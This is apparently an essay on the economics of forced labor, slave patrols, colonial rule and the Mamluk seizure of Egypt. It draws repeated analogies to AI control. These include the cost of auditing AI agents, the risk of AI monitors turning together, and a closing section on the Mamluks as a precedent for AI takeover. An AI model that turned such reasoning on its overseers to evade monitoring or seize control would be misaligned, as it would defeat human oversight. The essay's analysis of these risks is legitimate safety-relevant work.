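In the model, an employer buys a quantity of guns, *g*, and offers a worker terms. A worker who refuses gets the value of his life elsewhere, minus *g*. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level, *a*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the job succeeds. The employer sees whether the job succeeded but not how hard the worker tried. He pays a wage after a success and punishes the worker after a failure, since a worker who owns nothing cannot be fined.

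Each unit of guns, *g*, lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. He pays that wage only when the job succeeds, which happens with probability *a*, so he saves *a* × *g* on average. An employer who wants more effort expects to pay the wage more often, so guns save him more and he buys more of them. Guns also make each success cheaper, which makes it worth demanding more effort. Coercion and effort therefore rise together, and a forced worker can produce more than a free one.

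The worker, however, loses more than the employer gains. He is worse off by *g* whether he succeeds and gets a lower wage or fails and gets a heavier punishment. The employer saves money only when the worker succeeds, because punishing a failure earns him nothing. Even if effort stayed the same, together they would lose (1 − *a*) × *g*, plus the cost of the guns. This is a deadweight loss, meaning value that is destroyed rather than transferred. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in their model coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, even when it raises output. If guns are cheap enough, the employer will also force people to work past the point where the extra output is worth the strain.

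The result depends on what force is used for. An earlier paper, *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe 1990), models an employer who can threaten pain but cannot make the worker's alternatives worse. In that model, the worker never does worse than he would by leaving, and coercion usually increases efficiency. The later model's assumption is much more realistic for people whom slavers captured, or whom the law returned to their owners when they ran away. In both models, force falls on those with the worst alternatives. Chwe uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat children and not adults.

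In models of this kind, an employer who could observe effort perfectly would never have to punish anyone, because the threat would be enough. Frequent whipping may therefore be a sign that owners could not see well what people were doing, although some of it was plain cruelty or was meant to frighten those who watched.

The model offers another reason why coercion was rare in skilled work. When a worker becomes more valuable to his employer, the employer has a reason to coerce him harder. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the worker will then avoid learning skills that are useful only in his present job and put more into skills that would help him elsewhere. He may even want to sabotage his employer's equipment. If they are right, an owner who wanted skilled work would have to convince workers that he would not take advantage of what they learned, and making his threats less frightening would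 not be enough.

### Deterring and intercepting

An owner can remove the incentive to cheat by checking only a fraction of tasks, if the penalty is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker gains 10 by cheating on a task and loses 200 if caught. If the owner checks 5% of tasks at random, the worker's expected loss from cheating is 5% of 200, or 10, which cancels the gain. If each check costs 8, the owner spends an average of 0.40 per task on checking.

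Now suppose the work is hard to judge, and a check finds only a quarter of the cheating. The owner has to check four times as often, or 20% of tasks, and the cost rises to 1.60. More generally:

cost per task = (price of a check × gain from cheating) ÷ (penalty × share of cheating that a check finds)

These checks work by deterrence. The owner can inspect work a week later, even if it has already done harm, as long as the worker expects to be punished for bad work.

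But some workers are not deterred by random checks, perhaps because they expect to be far away before anyone looks, or have so little left that no penalty matters to them. To stop them, an owner has to check every task before the work takes effect, which costs 8 per task, twenty times as much as deterrence. If each check still finds only a quarter of the cheating, three-quarters gets through. Extra checks add nothing if all the inspectors miss the same things. If each inspector has an independent chance of noticing the problem, catching 95% of the cheating would take 11 checks, costing up to 88 per task.

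Most owners would not go that far. If one task in a hundred hides cheating that does 100 worth of damage, the expected loss is 1 per task, so spending 8 per task to prevent it would be foolish. At that price, even a perfect check pays for itself only if each case of cheating does at least 800 worth of damage. This is why owners could tolerate slow hoeing but might lock up gunpowder.

Doubling the penalty to 400 would halve the number of checks and save money if nothing else changed. But the owner loses output when punishment injures or kills a worker. Harsh punishment can also make workers angrier and increase the satisfaction they get from doing damage. If the gain from cheating doubles along with the penalty, the owner has to check just as often as before.

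Rewards can deter as penalties do, because a worker can lose them. If the man in the example also expected to be freed, valued that at 200, and would lose it by getting caught, the owner could check 2.5% of tasks at a cost of 0.20 each. A garden plot or a post as a craftsman worked similarly, as did family ties, which owners exploited by threatening to sell a husband, wife or child.

The cost of control depends mainly on how easy the work is to check and how much the worker minds being punished. An owner can get by with a few random inspections if the work is easy to check and the worker has something to lose. But if the work is hard to judge and no penalty deters the worker, as may prove true of some AI agents, the owner may not get reliable control however much he spends.

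## If guarding was costly, why did unfree labor stay profitable, and who paid?

Cotton suited an owner who relied on force because an overseer could see who had fallen behind in the row and weigh each picker's basket in the evening. In the American South, neighbors who owned no slaves also helped planters with guarding. Enslaved people sold for more in the year before the Civil War than ever before, so buyers clearly expected to profit. Anyone who concludes from the Soviet camps that control is unprofitable has to explain why these planters made money.

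### Returns on cotton plantations

In an Econlib entry on slavery, the economist Jeffrey Rogers Hummel puts the average return on enslaved people at 8 to 10% a year, about what capital earned elsewhere in the country. The return was ordinary because buyers had bid prices up until enslaved people were no more profitable than other investments. By the mid-1850s a prime field hand cost more than $1,200. Buyers paid that much because they expected him to produce far more over his life than it would cost to feed, house and manage him. If the costs of overseers and escapes had used up that surplus, nobody would have paid anything for him. The price is therefore good evidence that control was profitable for owners, though it leaves out what other people spent on guarding and what the enslaved suffered.

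In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman went further and argued that slavery was efficient. They compared each farm's output with the land, labor and capital it used. By this measure, slave farms were 28% more efficient than free Southern farms and 40% more efficient than free Northern farms. The Southern comparison is more informative because those farms had similar climates and often grew the same crops.

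Fogel and Engerman at first attributed much of slave plantations' efficiency advantage over free farms to rewards. Fenoaltea pointed out in 1981 that rewards could not explain the gap, because free employers could offer them too. Only slave owners could use force. Fogel and Engerman later put more weight on the gang system, in which drivers kept groups of workers moving at a set pace. They estimated that a worker in a gang did in about 35 minutes what a free farmer did in an hour, which is about 70% more work per hour. Their measure of efficiency counted workers but not how hard they worked, so the extra effort appeared as higher efficiency.

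The economic historian Gavin Wright objected that the figures came from the 1860 census, which recorded an exceptionally good cotton crop at a time of strong demand. Slave farms planted more of their land in cotton than free farms, many of which grew their own food first, so a good cotton year would have made slave farms look efficient regardless of their methods.

Other critics found plain mistakes. *Slavery, Profitability, and the Market Process* (Thornton, 1994) repeats an example from the historian Herbert Gutman. Fogel and Engerman cited the lack of enslaved prostitutes in Nashville's 1860 census as evidence that sexual exploitation was rarer than people thought, but that census listed no occupation for any enslaved person in the city. The error helps explain why many historians distrusted Fogel and Engerman's book, though it doesn't affect the farm figures.

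Most economic historians now accept that slavery was profitable and raised cotton output, but they attribute the extra output to force. Evidence from after emancipation supports this explanation. Formerly enslaved people worked almost one-third less, and gang labor nearly disappeared even though some planters offered much higher pay for it. Better seed explains much of the fourfold rise in cotton picking rates between 1801 and 1862, but not why slave farms produced more than free farms in the same year, since both could plant the same seed.

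### Workers who could not quit

The economist Suresh Naidu argued in 2020 that enslaved labor was expensive but easy to scale, because the workers could not quit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer employs ten free workers at $100 a year each. To attract an eleventh, he has to offer $110 and soon pay the others the same. The eleventh worker then costs him $210, including the ten raises. A planter might spend $150 a year on each enslaved worker, counting upkeep and interest on the purchase price. He pays more than the farmer for ten workers, but only $150 for the eleventh, so he can keep expanding after the farmer has stopped. The planter's workers also cannot leave for better pay in the middle of the harvest.

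This advantage depended on harming enslaved people. Hornbeck and Logan (2025) point out in *One Giant Leap* that planters could get more workers at a steady price only because traders could take people from their families and move them to the new cotton lands.

Naidu's argument matters for AI because an employer may be able to grow even when each worker is expensive to control. A company can often run another thousand AI agents for about what the last thousand cost, and none of them will resign, so it might expand quickly even if each agent needed expensive oversight.

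### What slave patrols cost

An owner could pay for his own overseers and hire men to chase people who escaped, but he also relied on slave codes and patrols outside the plantation. Lawrimore (2024) distinguishes this public security from private security because an owner could take patrols into account but could not control them. Taxpayers and people who owned no slaves paid for much of the public security.

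Patrol duty was compulsory for most able-bodied white men, who usually had to pay a fine or hire a substitute to avoid it. It was in effect a tax on time, and it fell on small slaveholders and on poor white men who owned no slaves. Rich planters could buy their way out much more easily.

Hummel estimated the cost of this duty in research for his 2001 dissertation, *Deadweight loss and the American Civil War*. He valued the riders' time at $4.5 million a year, based on the fines for missing patrol in all but three of the slave states. A man who rode when he could have paid presumably minded the duty less than the fine, which would make the estimate too high. But legislators may have set fines well below what a night's work and sleep were worth to a busy farmer, which would make it too low.

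The estimate covers only patrol duty, so it leaves out overseers, private slave catchers, courts, jails, the militia and federal marshals. Hummel calls it a lower bound on the loss from enforcement. He leaves out private spending partly because a planter who paid for his own guards would spend only as much as he got back in output. The estimate is also an average, so it does not show bad years. Commonplace's *investigating patrollers*, a review of Sally Hadden's history of the patrols, reports that revolts and wars led to demands for tighter surveillance.

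Even so, $4.5 million was only about 0.6% of the South's income in 1850, or 0.3% of the slave states' output in 1860. It came to $1.40 for each of the 3.2 million people enslaved in 1850. Hornbeck and Logan's figures imply that owners kept about $30 a year from each person's work, so paying for the patrols themselves would have taken only about 5% of that.

Thornton argues that slavery survived in the South because governments supported it, and he gives patrols as a main example. The cost of the patrols is too small to show this, but they may have been worth much more to owners than they cost. Hummel and Weingast (2006), in *The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*, estimate how the risk of escape affected prices. If *p* is the chance that a worker escapes for good in any year, and the interest rate is 10%, then:

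price with risk = price without risk × (1 − *p*) × 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + *p*)

At 10 percent interest, a field hand worth $1,200 with no risk of escape would be worth $1,187 if one in a thousand escaped each year, $1,080 if one in a hundred did, and $760 if one in twenty did. At the same rate, paying $1.40 a year for patrols forever is equivalent to paying $14 today. The patrols were therefore worth their cost to the owner of a prime field hand if they prevented about one escape a year per thousand such hands. Nobody knows how many escapes they prevented, but the number was probably higher than that.

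### Limits on freeing people

Laws against manumission also shifted the cost of control, because they limited owners' ability to sell workers their freedom. Such sales would have made neighbors' workers harder to hold. By the Civil War, seven slave states had banned manumission unless the legislature approved it. Others made freed people leave, or required owners to post bonds of as much as $1,000. An 1855 Louisiana law required an owner to provide $150 to ship the freed person to Africa.

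These laws made guarding easier by keeping people in work where they produced less. Someone who could have earned good money as a free carpenter might spend his life in a cotton field. He lost the most, but his owner also lost the chance to sell him his freedom at a profit, and customers lost his carpentry. A count of patrols leaves out these losses. In Delaware and Maryland, where free Black communities grew after the American Revolution, the threat of escape encouraged more owners to free people. By 1860, 90% of Delaware's Black residents and half of Maryland's were free.

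Thornton believes that slavery would have declined through the market if owners everywhere had been allowed to sell people their freedom. The historian Kenneth Stampp saw no sign that most owners would soon have found this worthwhile. Prices were rising, and cotton planters could make money from forced labor without offering freedom as a reward. Repealing the bans would probably have freed many people in towns and skilled trades first and had much less effect on the plantations.

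### Bringing in the free states

Slaveholders near the free states had the most to lose from escapes. The census recorded only about a thousand successful escapes in 1850, or 0.03% of the enslaved population. But most of those who ran were men of prime working age, and more than half came from five states in the upper South. Hummel and Weingast estimate that 5.7% of such men in Delaware escaped that year, compared with 0.02% in South Carolina. Delaware had few enslaved people, so its rate depends on a small number of cases. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) finds that ease of escape was closely related to where enslaved people lived in 1860.

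Congress passed a law in 1793 for returning fugitives, and northern states at first cooperated. In the following decades, several passed personal liberty laws, which gave accused fugitives legal protections such as a jury trial. In 1842 the Supreme Court ruled in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* that owners could seize fugitives themselves, but that states did not have to help. Seven northern legislatures then barred their officials from taking part or closed their jails to slave catchers.

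The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made the federal government responsible for returning people who escaped slavery. Its commissioners could issue warrants and send people south based on an affidavit from the owner's home state. The accused could not testify or have a jury. A commissioner earned $10 if he decided the person was a fugitive and $5 if he did not. Officials could force bystanders to help, and anyone who obstructed them risked six months in prison, a $1,000 fine, and $1,000 in damages for each person who escaped.

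The historian Stanley Campbell found records of 332 cases over the next ten years. In almost 90% of them, the captors took the person back to the South. Escapes recorded in the census fell from 1,011 in 1850 to 803 in 1860, although the enslaved population grew by more than 20%. Prime hands had usually sold for about 10% less in Richmond than in Charleston, but the gap narrowed to 6.5% in the late 1850s. Both changes are consistent with a lower risk of escape, but the census undercounted escapes and other factors also affected prices.

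The law also made many northerners angrier about slavery. Crowds attacked slave catchers and broke into jails, juries refused to convict the rescuers, and the government sometimes had to send soldiers. Some of the cost of holding people in Maryland and Virginia now fell on taxpayers and bystanders in the North, and none of it is in the $4.5 million.

### What the gains from emancipation measure

Estimates of what unfree labor cost whole economies are much larger than any estimate for patrols because they measure the loss from unfreedom, not the cost of guards. Hornbeck and Logan calculate that emancipation produced gains equivalent to a 4% to 35% rise in American productivity, though they agree that it reduced output. In their estimates, an enslaved person produced about $60 a year, of which $30 went to upkeep and $30 to the owner. A free person in southern farming produced about $40. For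 4 million people, the difference was $80 million, or about 2% of the country's output in 1860.

The gain appears only when Hornbeck and Logan count the costs that enslaved people bore. For each enslaved person, they estimate the cost to that person of living and working in slavery, then subtract the $60 that the labor cost an enslaver. They make the first estimate in several ways, and the result depends almost entirely on which one they use.

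| What the estimate counts | Cost to each enslaved person per year | Gain as a share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Pay needed to make gang labor acceptable | $100 | About 4% |
| The same, plus loss of control over the rest of their time | $180 | About 12% |
| Value that people place on their lives | $420 | About 35% |

The first row uses wages from gang labor contracts after the war, which were about two and a half times normal farm pay. Most freed people still refused such work, so the row's $100 figure is probably too low. The last row draws on studies of how much extra pay people want for jobs with a slightly higher risk of death, which typically imply that people value their lives at 100 to 200 times their annual income. Hornbeck and Logan use 150 times $40, or $6,000, and take 7% of that as the yearly cost of enslavement. Using 100 instead of 150 would reduce the gain from 35% to about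 21%.

They defend the comparison with testimony from formerly enslaved people who said they would rather die than go back. But the pay a miner wants for a small added risk may be a poor measure of the harm done by a lifetime of slavery. Even the lower estimates, which need fewer assumptions, show that slavery took more from the enslaved than owners gained.

Hornbeck and Logan mention enforcement spending as a further loss but set it aside to study the inefficiency that remains "even when coercion is free". Their 4% to 35% range therefore excludes spending on patrols and overseers. It also cannot be applied directly to AI, because nobody knows whether AI systems bear costs of their own.

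In Allen and colleagues' model, by contrast, ending slavery raises total output by 9.1%, because freed people leave southern farms for better jobs in manufacturing and services, many of them in the North. Actual southern output per person was still almost 20% below its prewar level in 1880, and southern states and employers did a great deal to keep Black workers from moving. In the model, ending slavery also reduces free workers' welfare by 0.7%, probably because they face more competition for jobs. If that is right, some white workers who resented patrol duty still gained a little from slavery overall.

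The best evidence that emancipation raised output comes from Russia. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017) compares provinces before and after the emancipation of 1861. In 1858 serfs made up 0.1% of the rural population in Arkhangelsk and 83% in Mogilev. If serfdom held back farming, provinces with many serfs should have improved more after 1861 than provinces with few. The comparison controls for permanent differences between provinces, empire-wide changes, and each province's existing trend.

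Serfdom may have been most common in places that would have improved anyway. To address this, Markevich and Zhuravskaya also used Catherine the Great's takeover of church lands and the serfs on them a century earlier. The takeover left some provinces with fewer privately owned serfs for reasons that had little to do with how their farms would develop after 1861.

They found that abolition raised the amount of grain harvested per unit of seed by 16.5% in an average province, equal to 39 years of normal progress. Industrial output rose by 48%. Army recruits from private estates were 1.35 centimeters taller if born after emancipation, which suggests they ate better as children. Emancipation itself produced all the gain in farming. The land reform that followed canceled nearly half of that gain, because it gave land to village communes, many of which periodically redistributed it among households,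 so families had less reason to improve their plots.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya think the gain came mainly because landlords could no longer raise a family's dues whenever it produced more, which economists call a ratchet effect. Emancipation fixed the dues, and harvests improved only in provinces where landlords had previously been unable to commit to keeping them steady. This may also explain why output rose in Russia but fell in the South. Many serfs farmed their own plots without close supervision and gained little from working harder, while drivers on cotton plantations could force the pace.

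Serfdom might have worked better if landlords could have watched everyone closely, but Markevich and Zhuravskaya conclude that monitoring cost too much. They did not measure how much landlords spent on bailiffs or the state spent on catching runaways.

### Control at other people's expense

Slaveholders understood that people take less care when someone else pays for their losses. During the debate over the 1850 Fugitive Slave Act, Senator Thomas Pratt of Maryland proposed that the federal Treasury compensate owners when northern hostility kept them from recovering a fugitive. Senators from farther south objected. One from Tennessee warned that this would free the slaves of the border states at the Treasury's expense, because owners who expected compensation would have less reason to prevent escapes or pursue those who escaped.

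Public patrols created the opposite problem by making force cheaper for owners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner can get a job done by paying a worker $8 or by forcing someone to do it, which requires $10 of guarding. If he has to pay for all the guarding, he will hire the worker. If the county covers $4 of it, force costs him only $6, so he chooses it and saves $2. The county's residents pay the other $4, and the worker loses the wage.

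Patrols also reduced the benefits an owner had to offer enslaved people to keep them from running away. In Lawrimore's model, enslavers take patrols into account when deciding what benefits to provide.

A company that pays for only part of the damage its AI agents do may choose an agent that needs heavy guarding over a more expensive one it can trust, even when the trusted agent would cost less overall, counting the damage that others pay for.

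## How did small minorities hold large majorities with few guards?

Owners paid little for guarding because taxpayers funded the patrols, but this does not explain why so few guards were enough. Richens (2009) shows in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’* that barely 3,000 European administrators ruled almost 90 million people in the British, French and Belgian colonies of Africa in the late 1930s. Minorities in this position usually set parts of the population against each other, gave people privileges they could lose, ruled through local authorities, and punished rebels harshly enough to frighten everyone else. Combining these methods reduced the number of guards they needed, but it had costs and risks that a count of guards leaves out.

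### Dividing the population

In 1816 Barbados had about 77,500 enslaved people, 16,000 whites and 3,000 free people of color. The free people of color could not testify against whites in court, but they had to serve in the militia, and their leaders hoped to win rights by supporting the planters. When enslaved people revolted that April, free men of color joined the white militiamen with little hesitation. Beckles (1985), in *The Slave-Drivers' War*, quotes a militia colonel who admired how the free men of color would dash alone into a house full of rebels. The next year free people of color gained the right to testify against whites.

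The planters secured this help with a legal concession that required them to give up almost nothing. The method worked only while the people in the middle expected more from the rulers than from a revolt. In Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) and Grenada in the 1790s, large numbers of free people of color helped organize the opposition to the planters.

### Privileges people could lose

Barbadian planters also allowed enslaved people to travel around the island and hold weekend dances, and boasted that planters elsewhere would not dare to do the same. They believed people treated this way would not rebel. Robert Haynes, a planter and member of the assembly, wrote that he had slept with his bedroom door open on the night the revolt began. His confidence had some basis, because the last known plot on the island had been in 1701.

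These privileges cost owners little and gave enslaved people something to lose, but they also made a revolt easier to organize. A literate enslaved man named Ben James often went to Bridgetown on Saturdays and came back with news of the antislavery campaign in England. The rebels settled their final plans at a dance on Good Friday. After the revolt, one plantation manager blamed the dances and lighter work for making people "put a value on themselves". He had a motive for saying so, since planters wanted to show that they had treated enslaved people well and that abolitionists had caused the trouble.

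### Ruling through chiefs

The historian Anthony Kirk-Greene, a former colonial officer, called Africa's European administrators the "thin white line". Most were district officers, each responsible for a large rural area. Richens counted them from official staff lists for about 1937.

| Territory | Africans per European administrator | Administrators per 100,000 Africans |
|---|---|---|
| French Congo | 5,843 | 17.1 |
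| Belgian Congo | 15,084 | 6.6 |
| Kenya | 18,697 | 5.3 |
| All British colonies in the count | 37,374 | 2.7 |
| Nigeria | 56,428 | 1.8 |
| Niger | 203,076 | 0.5 |

By comparison, the Soviet camps and colonies had 5,600 guards per 100,000 inmates in 1941. But the African figures leave out soldiers, police, technical departments and every African who worked for the government.

Richens also corrected some of Kirk-Greene's numbers. Kirk-Greene and many others had put the Belgian Congo at about 35,000 Africans per administrator, but that count omitted 412 European agents who worked in the districts. Including them cuts the ratio by more than half. For Nigeria in 1920, Kirk-Greene gave 331 administrators, while Richens found 265 on the official list. Some of the men on these lists were on leave or ill, and the population figures were little better than informed guesses. Still, under any plausible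 correction, there were very few administrators relative to the population.

A more important disagreement is about how so few administrators kept control. Kirk-Greene attributed their power to coercion, collaborators, confidence and competence, and stressed the last two. Richens sides with historians who think African collaborators mattered most. Court evidence supports this view, because colonies with fewer administrators per head tended to send more of their cases to customary courts. In Nigeria these courts heard over 90% of cases in 1955. British officials also said openly that they depended on local rulers. Lugard (1926), in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, called cooperation the "key-note of success", above all between provincial staff and native rulers.

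In northern Nigeria, emirs already had officials who collected taxes and judged disputes, so the British placed themselves above the emirs and left most of this system in place. Southeastern Nigeria had no such hierarchy, so the British appointed "warrant chiefs", whose authority came only from their government warrants.

Africans paid for much of this system through local taxes. By the late 1940s one local authority in Nyasaland (now Malawi) was spending 47% of its budget on administration, mainly on chiefs and their councilors, and the district commissioner said this left little for anything else. In one part of Kenya the share was 9%. Chiefs also provided services any government would need, so not all of their pay was a cost of control. Even so, counting only European officials leaves out most of the people who kept order and most of what they cost.

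Ruling with few officials also achieved less. *Masters of all they surveyed?*, a Times Higher Education review of a later book by Kirk-Greene, concludes that most colonial governments could do little beyond maintaining law and order. Most of their subjects farmed their own land, and officials usually wanted them to pay taxes and keep the peace. A sugar planter wanted a full day of hard labor from every worker, which no district officer could have enforced on 37,000 people.

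Administrators who depended on chiefs had to accommodate the chiefs' interests. The French tolerated slavery in West Africa after their conquest because they needed the support of African elites. In the 1930s chiefs in the Gold Coast (now Ghana) organized cocoa hold-ups, in which farmers refused to sell their crop. Once the British had accepted custom as a source of authority, they had to listen to frequent arguments about what the custom was. One official complained that inventing "ancient" traditions had become common in the countryside.

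These arguments helped the government because they turned people against each other. An official in the Gold Coast reported in 1930 that disturbances were always "faction fights". But chiefs spent heavily on lawsuits over land, and farmers ultimately paid for them. Farmers also had to spend money to maintain the social standing that protected their claims to land, which left less to invest in growing crops.

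Colonial governments saved money by employing few administrators, but this may have left their subjects' descendants poorer. Richens found that colonies with more administrators per head had faster economic growth after independence, especially where political authority had been decentralized before colonial rule. The relationship may not be causal, because Europeans may have sent more administrators to places with better prospects. Richens concluded that the main influences on staffing had little direct effect on growth, but a comparison of 33 colonies cannot rule out this explanation.

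### Punishment as a warning

Governments with few guards also relied on fear of reprisals after a revolt. The Barbados rebels killed one white militiaman in battle. By September 1816, according to Beckles, the governor had reported 144 executions, another 70 death sentences and 123 sentences of transportation off the island. An anonymous writer at the time estimated that just under a thousand enslaved people were killed in battle or executed.

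Jamaica's planters had even more reason to rely on terror. Momodu (2017), in *The Baptist War (1831-1832)*, reports that enslaved people there outnumbered whites by twelve to one and that as many as 60,000 joined the revolt that began in December 1831. Courts tried 627 people and executed more than half of them. They hanged some on the estates the rebels had burned, where the people they had worked with would see it. But the courts prosecuted only a handful of people from most estates, because planters wanted the survivors frightened and back at work.

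An execution was cheap compared with years of extra guards, but it destroyed what the owner regarded as valuable property. In 1811 two Barbadian owners asked the island's council for £25 each for people it had executed. At that rate, compensation for the 144 executions of 1816 would have shifted £3,600 of owners' losses to the public.

Exemplary punishment deters revolt only if people believe that obedience will keep them safe. After the fighting in Barbados, militiamen killed people who had taken no part in the revolt, including some who had hidden from the rebels and were returning to their estates. Anyone who expected the militia to kill him regardless had less reason to stay out of the next revolt. News of the executions in Jamaica also helped persuade Parliament and the British public that slavery could continue only through more and more violence, and Parliament passed an act to abolish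 it in 1833.

### Drivers as guards and rebels

Chiefs and militiamen of color are examples of delegated guarding, in which rulers use members of the controlled population, or another subordinate group, to watch and discipline others. The Soviet camps did this by arming prisoners. On plantations, the usual delegate was the driver, an enslaved member of the gang who often punished the others.

A driver saved the planter from hiring a white overseer for each gang and knew the workers far better than an outsider could. In return, drivers received better food and clothing, more freedom to move about, and higher status. *The Driver's Story*, a study by the historian Randy Browne reviewed by Lukkes (2025) in *Book Reviews*, is based mostly on British Caribbean records from 1808 to 1834. Browne describes how a driver who was too lenient could lose the planter's favor, while one who was too harsh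 could lose the workers' respect, which he needed to get anything done. Drivers also often spoke for the workers in disputes. Browne argues that most drivers were trying to survive and were generally neither rebels at heart nor willing accomplices.

Drivers were nevertheless prominent in many revolts. Beckles lists 22 principal organizers of the Barbados revolt, 14 of them drivers. The others included a carpenter, a mason, a cooper, a domestic servant and three people whose occupations are unknown. Jackey, the head driver at Simmons plantation, coordinated the groups and held meetings at his home. Another driver, John, carried his messages across the island. Bussa, the chief driver at Bayleys plantation, is popularly remembered as the main leader, but McNaught (2017), in *The 1816 Barbados Slave Revolt*, argues that leadership was collective.

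Enslaved people in trusted positions helped organize revolts elsewhere too. In August 1791, some 200 coachmen, drivers, domestic servants and others whom planters trusted met to plan the uprising in Saint-Domingue, according to Fick's *The Revolution Commences*. Charles Deslondes, who led a revolt in Louisiana in 1811, was a driver. Drivers' freedom to move about helped the rebels plan that revolt, according to 64 Parishes, an online encyclopedia of the state. A driver could visit another estate without arousing suspicion, and people were used to following his orders.

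The best-known leader of the 1831 revolt in Jamaica was Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist preacher. The courts convicted a disproportionate number of drivers and craftsmen. Alexander Gow, the head driver at Castle Wemyss, posted guards on the estate, opened its storehouse and shared out the food. The authorities later sentenced him to hang on the estate. But at Plumb Pen, rebels attacked the head man, Alexander Ogilvie, and threatened to kill him if he sent people out to work. Prosecutors also expected people who led at work to lead revolts, so court records may exaggerate how many drivers took charge.

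These cases show that drivers often led revolts, but not that a large share of drivers took part in them. Nobody has an exact count of drivers in Barbados, but if one enslaved person in fifty was a driver, the island had about 1,550. Drivers would then have been about thirty times as common among the organizers as in the enslaved population, yet the 14 on the list would be less than 1% of all drivers, in the island's only slave rebellion. A planter would have been right to expect that his own driver would probably never rebel, but that drivers would lead any revolt that came.

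The privileges that made drivers effective organizers may also have made some workers unwilling to follow them. Organizers in Barbados threatened to burn the houses of people who would not join. Beckles suggests that field workers resented the privileges of drivers and craftsmen and doubted their motives.

Black soldiers in the British army proved more reliable in Barbados than the drivers had. The army had bought many of the men in its West India regiments as slaves, and they lived in barracks apart from the plantations. In 1816 the British commander sent about 150 of them to Bayleys, where an estimated 400 rebels had gathered, while he rested his white troops seven miles away. Some rebels did not believe that Black soldiers would fight them, and others may have mistaken the soldiers for reinforcements from Haiti. The soldiers killed 40 rebels and captured 70.

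Separating guards from the people they guarded made the guards less likely to change sides. But guards who lived, trained and fought together could act together against the ruler.

### How slave soldiers took Egypt

Muslim rulers bought slave soldiers because they distrusted the alternatives. A ruler's relatives could claim his throne, and tribal allies had their own leaders and could go home. A boy brought by slave traders from the steppes north of the Black Sea had no family in the country and depended on his buyer. By the reign of the caliph al-Mu'tasim (833–842), slave soldiers had become the mainstay of the army, as Amitai explains in *Military Slavery in the Islamic World*. They had helped him take power, and he built a new capital, Samarra, to house them.

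In Egypt these soldiers were called Mamluks, from an Arabic word meaning "owned". They trained for years, often for more than a decade, and converted to Islam. Their master then freed them and gave them positions, and the best received the income from land. They stayed loyal to him because he controlled their careers. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* retells a story from the civil war of 811 to 819 in which a commander whose army had fled urged his slaves to save themselves. They refused, crippled their own horses so they could not escape, and attacked.

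Al-Salih Ayyub, Egypt's sultan in the 1240s, feared his relatives, so he bought Mamluks on a large scale. He housed about a thousand of them, who became known as the Bahriyya, in barracks on an island in the Nile. In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died as the French army advanced. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had been enslaved herself, hid his death with the help of a few officials and commanders. In early 1250 the Mamluks helped defeat the French and capture Louis.

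Al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived to take the throne and began to threaten the senior Mamluks' positions, so they killed him on May 2, 1250. They first made Shajar al-Durr ruler, then replaced her with one of their own commanders and briefly placed a child from the old dynasty beside him as sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt for 267 years, until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

### A precedent for AI takeover?

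A half-joking essay by anchovyhouse, *al-Mamluk Takeover*, treats these events as a precedent for AI systems seizing power from their makers. The Mamluks' masters trained them to be loyal, gave them more and more responsibility, and lost control of them during a crisis. The Mamluks then took over the buying and training of new Mamluks, which the essay compares to AI systems that can copy and improve themselves. It concludes that initial alignment does not guarantee lasting alignment, and that skill and the ability to act together when the state was weak were enough for the Mamluks to take power without superhuman intelligence.

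The Bahriyya Mamluks were soldiers rather than a workforce. They numbered about a thousand in a country of several million, where peasants did most of the work. Middle East Forum's *Military Slaves*, a summary of Daniel Pipes's book on the subject, describes men of slave origin who served as officers and then rose to the highest posts in administration and politics. In 1250 one part of the elite replaced another, and the peasants went on paying taxes and rents to new masters. The case is therefore evidence about the risk from trusted guards, but it offers little evidence about revolts by workers.

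The essay also exaggerates how surprising the coup was. Amitai reports that slave soldiers joined a successful plot to kill the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861 because they thought his policies threatened them. Rulers in Egypt had this warning for almost four centuries but still bought Mamluks, presumably because their own relatives seemed the more immediate danger.

Mamluk rule also did not prevent dynasties, contrary to the essay's claim. The sons of Mamluks were not supposed to become Mamluks, and land grants went back to the state when the holder died. But Qalawun, one of al-Salih's Mamluks, became sultan in 1279, and his descendants held the throne for most of the following century, though powerful commanders often ruled through them.

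The essay's main lesson still holds after these corrections, but it needs to be more precise. The training seems to have worked, since the Bahriyya fought for al-Salih while he lived and for his state after he died. However, they owed their careers to al-Salih, and Turanshah had not bought, trained or promoted them. When Turanshah threatened their positions, they had little reason to obey him and had just shown that they were the strongest force in the country. Their murder of him looks more like a response to that threat than the last step of a long-hidden plan. For AI, the nearest parallel is a system that a company trusts to monitor its other systems.

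### What delegation saves and what it risks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planter can hire ten white overseers for £50 a year each, or appoint ten drivers who each cost £25 in extra rations and lost field labor. Drivers save him £250 a year. If a revolt would destroy £25,000 worth of property, the saving disappears once drivers raise the yearly chance of a revolt by one percentage point:

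largest extra risk worth taking = yearly saving ÷ loss if the delegates turn

The planter knows exactly how much he saves but can only guess at the extra risk. After a century without a revolt, as in Barbados, that risk would look like zero.

Hired guards also fail, but they tend to fail one at a time, when one gets drunk or takes a bribe. Delegates share grievances, know each other and can give orders that people are used to following, so they are more likely to turn together. When they did, the outcome depended on who else had weapons. The drivers of Barbados faced a white militia, free men of color, Black soldiers and British regulars, who all had different reasons to fight for the planters. Turanshah's most powerful soldiers were the Mamluks who killed him, and he had no other force strong enough to stop them.

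## How often did control fail, and what made it fail?

Large revolts were uncommon, and rulers defeated nearly all of them. *Ten Great Slave Revolts in Colonial America and the United States* (Mark, 2025) reports between 250 and 311 revolts from about 1663 to 1860, or fewer than two a year, using the historian Herbert Aptheker's definition. Aptheker counted plots as well as outbreaks, and required only ten participants. The Institute of Historical Research's *New frontiers in American slave revolts* (2017) quotes the historian Peter Kolchin, who judged that most were minor incidents that local forces quickly put down or stopped in advance.

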